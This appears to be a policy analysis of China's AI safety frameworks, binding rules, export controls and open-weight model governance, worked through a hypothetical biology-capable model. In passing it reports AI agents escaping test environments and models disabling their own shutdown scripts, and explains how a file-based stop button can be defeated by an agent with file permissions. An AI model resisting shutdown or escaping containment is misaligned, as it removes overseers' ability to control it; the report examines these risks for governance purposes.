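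A simulated attack is only partial evidence, because a practice network may be much easier to break into than a well-defended company's network. Escapes from the test environment are harder to dismiss. TC260 also explains that an agent's reasoning error can become an attack because the agent already has permission to use the network, run programs and change files. If the sandbox and monitoring are weak, nothing stops it from acting on a bad decision. This suggests withholding any permission the task doesn't need.

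The change also makes it harder for regulators to assign responsibility. The police have a suspect when a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware. But if an agent breaks into a hospital's network while looking for data that its user legitimately wanted, nobody intended the attack, and the user, the company that deployed the agent and the model's developer can each blame the others.

### Weapons and biology

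The treatment of weapons changed most between the first two editions, when TC260 added retrieval as a source of dangerous knowledge. The 2026 edition's preface and governing principles don't name nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This is weak evidence that TC260 gave these weapons lower priority, because the 2024 principles didn't name them either, although the 2024 list of risks did.

In the CAC's statement on biology, Wang said in Chinese that AI lowers the barrier to entry in biology, genetics and other fields of high ethical risk, and could lead to research that crosses ethical limits. Wang didn't mention weapons, terrorism or epidemics, and made the point in the same passage as illegal content and falling demand for traditional labour. The statement is narrower than some English coverage suggests. AI Safety in China summarised it in a headline about loss of control and "AIxBio"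 risks, a label that many readers will associate with engineered pathogens.

The remark could still matter for biosecurity, because a lower barrier that lets unqualified people edit genes irresponsibly would probably also help someone who wants to do harm. The two problems call for different responses, though, since an ethics committee can stop a reckless university project but a terrorist would not seek its approval. In this statement, the CAC addresses AI that gets out of control much more directly than AI that helps to make a biological weapon.

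### Open-weight models

Framework 3.0 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models in one clause. TC260 objects that the developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, that the rules are not transparent, and that outsiders can hardly audit them. Users of open models may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and no one can update or repair every copy.

The point about repairs is a significant addition. If someone finds a way to get a model on a company's servers to explain nerve agents, the company can fix the flaw for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but anyone who kept the old one can still use it.

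The two lists describe different kinds of problem. Poor transparency makes a closed model harder to trust and study, whereas removable safeguards make an open model easier to misuse. TC260 doesn't say which is worse, and a government that supports open-source AI has an obvious reason to avoid the question. There is also a serious case for openness. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders and attackers use similar skills, and much weaker for chemical or biological weapons.

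### Grades and responsibilities

The 2026 governing principles keep the three grading factors from 2025, slightly reworded, and add that countermeasures should match the grade. China Central Television's official coverage, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), presents this link as one of the main differences from earlier editions. The link would make the grades more useful, provided that regulators agree on what each level requires.

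The division of work has changed less than the headings have, because developers are responsible for development whether the guidelines are organized by groups of people or by stages of the life cycle. China Central Television reports that companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal from service, while the government writes rules and standards and monitors the results. Including withdrawal makes sense for a chatbot, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fully withdraw it after releasing the weights.

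TC260 also promotes regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new technology and correct mistakes under official supervision. The term is confusing because the document also covers models escaping from technical sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, and it offers no protection against a model escaping unless the regulator also requires technical isolation.

### Whether the countermeasures kept up

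In the official English texts, the list of risks grew from about 8 pages in 2024 to 19 in 2026, while the technical countermeasures grew slightly faster, from 4 pages to 12. Page counts are a crude measure of attention to catastrophic risk because both lists also cover subjects such as biased data and leaks of personal information.

TC260 has made the most progress on loss of control. The 2024 edition gave general advice on emergency management, the 2025 edition added emergency stops, and the 2026 edition added a long appendix on agents. The Framework's fifth principle now also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as the Politburo requested in April 2025.

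Testing may be improving too, although two officials from organisations that helped draft Framework 3.0 gave China Central Television different impressions. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Outside verification would be valuable for catastrophic risks, since a company that chooses all its own tests can leave out those likely to reveal problems. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said regular professional testing was still urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails. The system Li described will not catch much until such testing is in place.

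On other subjects, the warnings have expanded more than the countermeasures. The main countermeasures in the 2025 edition did little to address retrieval or criminals who retrain open models, and the 2026 preface calls only for vigilance about self-accelerating AI.

Measurements of the models agree with the new warnings. AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, it reported that Concordia AI's indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold.

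One-click control, a form of emergency stop, was among the best ideas in the 2025 edition, but a year later TC260 was citing models that disable their own shutdown scripts. If the script is a file on the same computer as the agent, and the agent has permission to change files there, the button may do nothing. An external stop that cuts the agent's network connection or cancels its credentials is much harder for the agent to disable.

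## What the documents require of a foundation-model developer

A hypothetical example shows how the documents apply together. In late 2026, a company finishes training a foundation model that is unusually good at biology. Someone with a biology degree and a simple laboratory could use the model to grow a dangerous pathogen, because it explains the difficult steps and catches mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt. The company plans to publish the model's weights and run a public chatbot on it.

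No binding AI rule in China requires the company to find out whether its model can do this. Several binding rules apply along the way, but they deal with other matters or take effect only after somebody has noticed the problem:

| Stage | Documents that apply | Binding? | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Framework; Interim Measures, Articles 7 and 8; ethics measures of April 2026 | All except the Framework | Use lawful data; set up an ethics committee |
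| Internal testing | Framework; industry commitments | No | Nothing |
| Release of weights | Framework; export registration since October 2026 | Only the registration | Register the export if the model is on the official list |
| Public launch | Interim Measures; GB/T 45654-2025 | The measures are; the standard is voluntary in law | Assess the service, mainly for content, and file |
| Serious incident | Interim Measures; emergency-response guide | Only the measures | Stop illegal output on its own service, correct the model and report |

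### Training and internal testing

In the Framework, TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data on biological weapons out of training, but the company can ignore this advice without penalty. Articles 7 and 8 of the Interim Measures apply because the company plans a public service, but a collection of lawfully obtained microbiology papers satisfies them. The ethics measures come closest to a real check at this stage. A careful committee could require a biology test before training continues, although the company sets up that committee itself.

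*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose the company runs one for biology, and the volunteers who have the model do far better than those without it. TC260 would want a detailed report of the result, but the company doesn't have to write one, show it to a regulator or delay the project.

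Regulators would also struggle to find out for themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps China's most capable evaluator of advanced models, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. Triolo's account appears in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection on the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

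Officials who learned of a danger would have plenty of power to act. The government can certainly stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026). Zhou Hui, the lead drafter of one of the scholarly proposals for an AI law, wants to write a similar power into statute. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou's "safety valve" would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. The State Council could use this power only if it knew about the danger.

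California would require more of the company. *Frontier Safety Policies* describes a state law, in force since January 2026, that requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone with biological weapons. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

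### Release of the weights

Under the Interim Measures, a developer can probably publish its model weights without notifying regulators. The text is somewhat ambiguous, but practice seems settled. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* in October 2025 that releasing a model on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face requires no filing. The experts included employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish weights this way and presumably know what the CAC expects.

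On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Until the revised list takes effect, anyone who wants to transfer one of these technologies abroad, or license it for use there, has a binding duty to register first. The joint announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to give details of themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

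Publishing model weights worldwide seems to count as an export. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that the proposed controls do not apply to foreigners using a model through a website, app or API. The export rules therefore cover weights but not services, the reverse of the Interim Measures.

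Catastrophic misuse was one of the reasons for the change. MOFCOM's spokesperson told reporters that some of these technologies could harm national security and humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained them. But the examples were about cyberattacks. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. It also covers pathogen-related technologies, but lists them under biomedicine, so they probably don't include a language model that gives biological advice.

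The main information that the announcement requires from exporters does not include safety tests. The planned permanent rules would give open-source releases of AI technology automatic licences or similarly quick treatment. The company could therefore register its weights without mentioning the pathogen.

Release matters more than any other stage because the company can't recall or repair copies of the model afterward. The Interim Measures also don't apply when a person runs the model at home without offering it to others, because that person isn't providing a service.

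Chinese developers also commonly release their leading models openly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and open weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. A dangerous capability in such a popular model could spread widely before anyone noticed it.

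The size of the best models offers some protection against misuse. A senior engineer at the developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten national security. Webster adds that the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to work at full capacity. These hardware requirements offer more protection against thousands of copies attacking networks at once than against someone using a model to help make a pathogen. That person needs only one copy, can run it slowly or rent the hardware, and may find that somebody has already made a smaller version.

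### Public launch and a serious incident

The company next opens its chatbot to the public. A general chatbot can sway opinion, so the company must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. The assessment's test questions do not have to cover pathogens.

Because of the earlier biology test, the company may have a legal duty to fix the problem before launch. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids harm to people's health, and a lawyer could argue that this requires a provider to fix a problem it knows about. That is a sensible reading of a very general clause, but it gives companies a reason not to test, because a competitor that never looked for the ability would have no known problem to fix.

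An official could also ask about biology during filing, and the company would then have to add safeguards to the chatbot. If the company had already released the model's weights, it would be too late to add safeguards to them.

According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, platforms that host human-like companion chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly active users have had to submit a security assessment since 15 July 2026. The company would therefore face an extra assessment if it turned its chatbot into a popular virtual friend, but the chatbot's biological capabilities would still not trigger one.

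Two people might try to grow the pathogen, one using the chatbot and the other using downloaded weights. If a moderator notices the chatbot user's questions, Article 14 imposes a binding duty on the company to stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. The emergency-response guide adds only voluntary advice, and the case might rank low on its severity scale.

A company that releases a model's weights for download never sees what people ask their own copies. If investigators trace an outbreak to the model, no binding AI rule requires the company to warn everyone else who has a copy, and it couldn't reach most of them.

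### Whether to exempt open models

In a May 2025 essay summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin of China University of Political Science and Law argued for exempting open-source AI from some legal duties and liability. They said open models widen access to the technology, encourage innovation and make China less dependent on foreign technology. They also said outsiders can audit the models, report misuse and help to manage the risks.

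Under their strict conditions, the developer must not make money from the model, and publishing the weights alone is not enough. The model must not contain backdoors or behave deceptively. The developer must also disclose where its data came from, publish a risk assessment, take steps against misuse and repair vulnerabilities that users report. A developer that did all this could skip duties such as algorithm registration, because it would already have given the public the relevant information.

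The company in the example would fail these tests if it published only the weights or charged for its chatbot. Many leading Chinese developers would probably fail too, since they sell access to the models they release. The proposal is stricter than current practice, in which a commercial developer can publish weights alone without filing.

The documents' requirements are weakest on safeguards after release. *AI Safety in China* expresses doubt that developers can monitor or patch open models in practice without further technical advances. The risk assessment would help with pathogen risks only if it covered weapons, and a very detailed assessment might show malicious users which model to download.

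Zhang Linghan also co-wrote the *Science* article, which urged more caution with the most capable models. According to AI Safety in China, it asked developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of these systems. The article presents openness as necessary for international cooperation, and cooperation as necessary for institutions that can enforce standards against recklessness and misuse. For the company, more caution could mean anything from publishing its biology results to keeping the weights private.

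Cheung and Wang describe later proposals that are more definite. Huang Li would prohibit developers from publishing weights that could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a court roundtable in May 2026. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed.

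The company could not publish its weights under Huang's rule. Under Chen's, the outcome would depend on whether officials saw help with pathogens as a national security matter. Someone would have to test the model under either proposal, the step missing from the current rules.

Webster thinks a laboratory demonstration of an AI-assisted pathogen could persuade China's leaders to act, though they might improve data filtering or model refusals rather than ban open release. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American developers, whose models are about six months ahead, would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. China would then have time to block its own next release. That plan works only if the Americans recognise the danger and disclose it quickly, and it doesn't address Chinese models that are already public.

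### What developers do voluntarily

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies* quotes their promise to assess safety "before models and services are made public", which covers releasing a model's weights as well as launching a chatbot. The companies also promised to keep testing throughout a model's life, including with red teams, who try to make the model misbehave.

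A new version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed in 2024 joined, but DeepSeek was absent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. A signatory with the invented company's model would struggle to justify not testing it for biological risks, but failing to test would not break any law.

MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI had made more specific promises at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, publish a safety framework and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model. None of the three has published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies*. Eight of the 20 signatories worldwide have not published one, so the problem is not limited to Chinese companies.

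Few Chinese developers publish test results either. Concordia AI surveyed 13 and found that only three had published risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack but kept the results private. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people at the conference said American chip controls leave the laboratories with less computing power for testing. That is probably partly true, but a company with the resources to train a frontier model presumably has the resources to run a biology test.

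The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more demanding scheme in July 2025, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, which is very close to what the invented model does. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release, but the scheme is voluntary.

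Some signs of change appeared in autumn 2026. AI Safety in China reported a new safety department at ByteDance, curbs on cyber offence in Kimi and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A staged release can let a developer see how people misuse its service before publishing the weights.

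### Test results on Chinese models

Concordia AI's monitoring platform assesses models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers for risks of cyberattack, biological misuse, chemical misuse and loss of control. Concordia evaluates the models itself, so it can compare developers and track changes over time, which is difficult with companies' own reports. The platform launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and was then the first monitoring platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

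Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. A year earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia had found that no recent model had crossed any of their red lines. The two sets of tests used different scales, but a model like the one in the example is probably more plausible now than it was in 2025.

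In November 2025 the think tank CAICT published figures on cyberattack from tests of 15 open-source coding models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used more advanced tricks.

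Webster notes that American and British government evaluators found recent Chinese models to be well behind the best American ones in offensive cyber ability. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

### How seriously regulators take catastrophic risk

Observers explain the gap between the Framework's warnings and the binding rules in different ways. Sheehan and Singer suggest the Framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, in which case the gap exists partly because these have not been written yet. Others think regulators still care mainly about content, so the gap may last. *Frontier Safety Policies* argues that China could extend its existing assessments and emergency procedures to catastrophic risk.

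The events of 2026 give mixed support to the idea that the Framework previews binding rules. Within a year, TC260 turned the five risk levels of Framework 2.0 into a draft standard, but the standard is voluntary and applies to applications. The export controls are binding and address some of the same cyber dangers as Framework 3.0, but they probably didn't come from it. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July, two months before Framework 3.0 appeared, that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

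Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, describes a different pattern, in which Chinese regulators step in when a technology begins to cause tangible social concern. The rules on AI companions fit this pattern well, but a model's ability to help with pathogens does not cause such concern until somebody uses it.

Graylin gives first-hand evidence that regulators care mainly about content. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Graylin found that weapons misuse received comparatively little attention and that laboratories paid almost no attention to loss of control. Human Rights in China (2026) cites a July 2026 report that also found that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

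Triolo, in the same collection, thought the Chinese idea of safety was beginning to expand to include loss of control, cyber operations and weapons. Triolo's and Graylin's accounts are partly compatible because Triolo writes mostly about research institutes and evaluators, while Graylin writes mostly about regulators and companies.

Events have supported Triolo's view on loss of control. Xi Jinping called for better measures to guard against it in his speech at the conference, and in September the CAC and TC260 publicly warned of it and described reported incidents. Sheehan, whom Webster cites, cautions that "control" in Xi's speech means more than AI going rogue. But the CAC's examples included agents that broke out of test environments.

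Graylin seems closer to the truth on biology. A November 2025 government white paper on arms control warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not mention AI in its passages on biological weapons. The CAC's September 2026 remark on biology was about unethical research and did not mention weapons. Graylin expected misuse in cyber, biology and chemistry to be a more promising subject for cooperation than loss of control, but Chinese regulators have since said much more in public about models escaping human control than about models helping people make pathogens.

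Laboratory leaders also told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their weights, even as the press reported plans for export controls. One possible explanation Graylin offered was that the controls would be narrower than a general move to closed models, and the October announcement supports this.

In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority and considered it unlikely in the near term. But it also rated the possible harm as very severe and called for long-term monitoring, which makes the ranking weaker evidence of indifference. By September 2026, TC260 was citing models that had disabled their shutdown scripts, so at least the early steps toward loss of control now look much more likely than they did to CAICT.

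According to ChinAI, CAICT also invited companies to have their models assessed in June and July 2026, with certificates and public results to follow. The 2025 report entirely omitted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had earlier stressed their importance. For the pathogen, this omission is more worrying than the ranking.

Events in 2026 most strengthened the argument that China could redirect its existing tools. Officials have revised the export list repeatedly since 2001, and two ministries extended registration to large AI models with a single announcement. The numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 apply to the content of a model's answers and do not measure its abilities, so *Frontier Safety Policies* goes a little too far when it also treats them as a sign that regulators will set standards for capabilities.

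It mainly recommends that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety policies tied to dangerous capabilities. The CAC could ask for these evaluations during filing, but that would not cover developers that publish weights without ever offering a service. MOFCOM could ask for biological test results when a developer registers an open release. For models on MOFCOM's list, it would ask before the weights were public.
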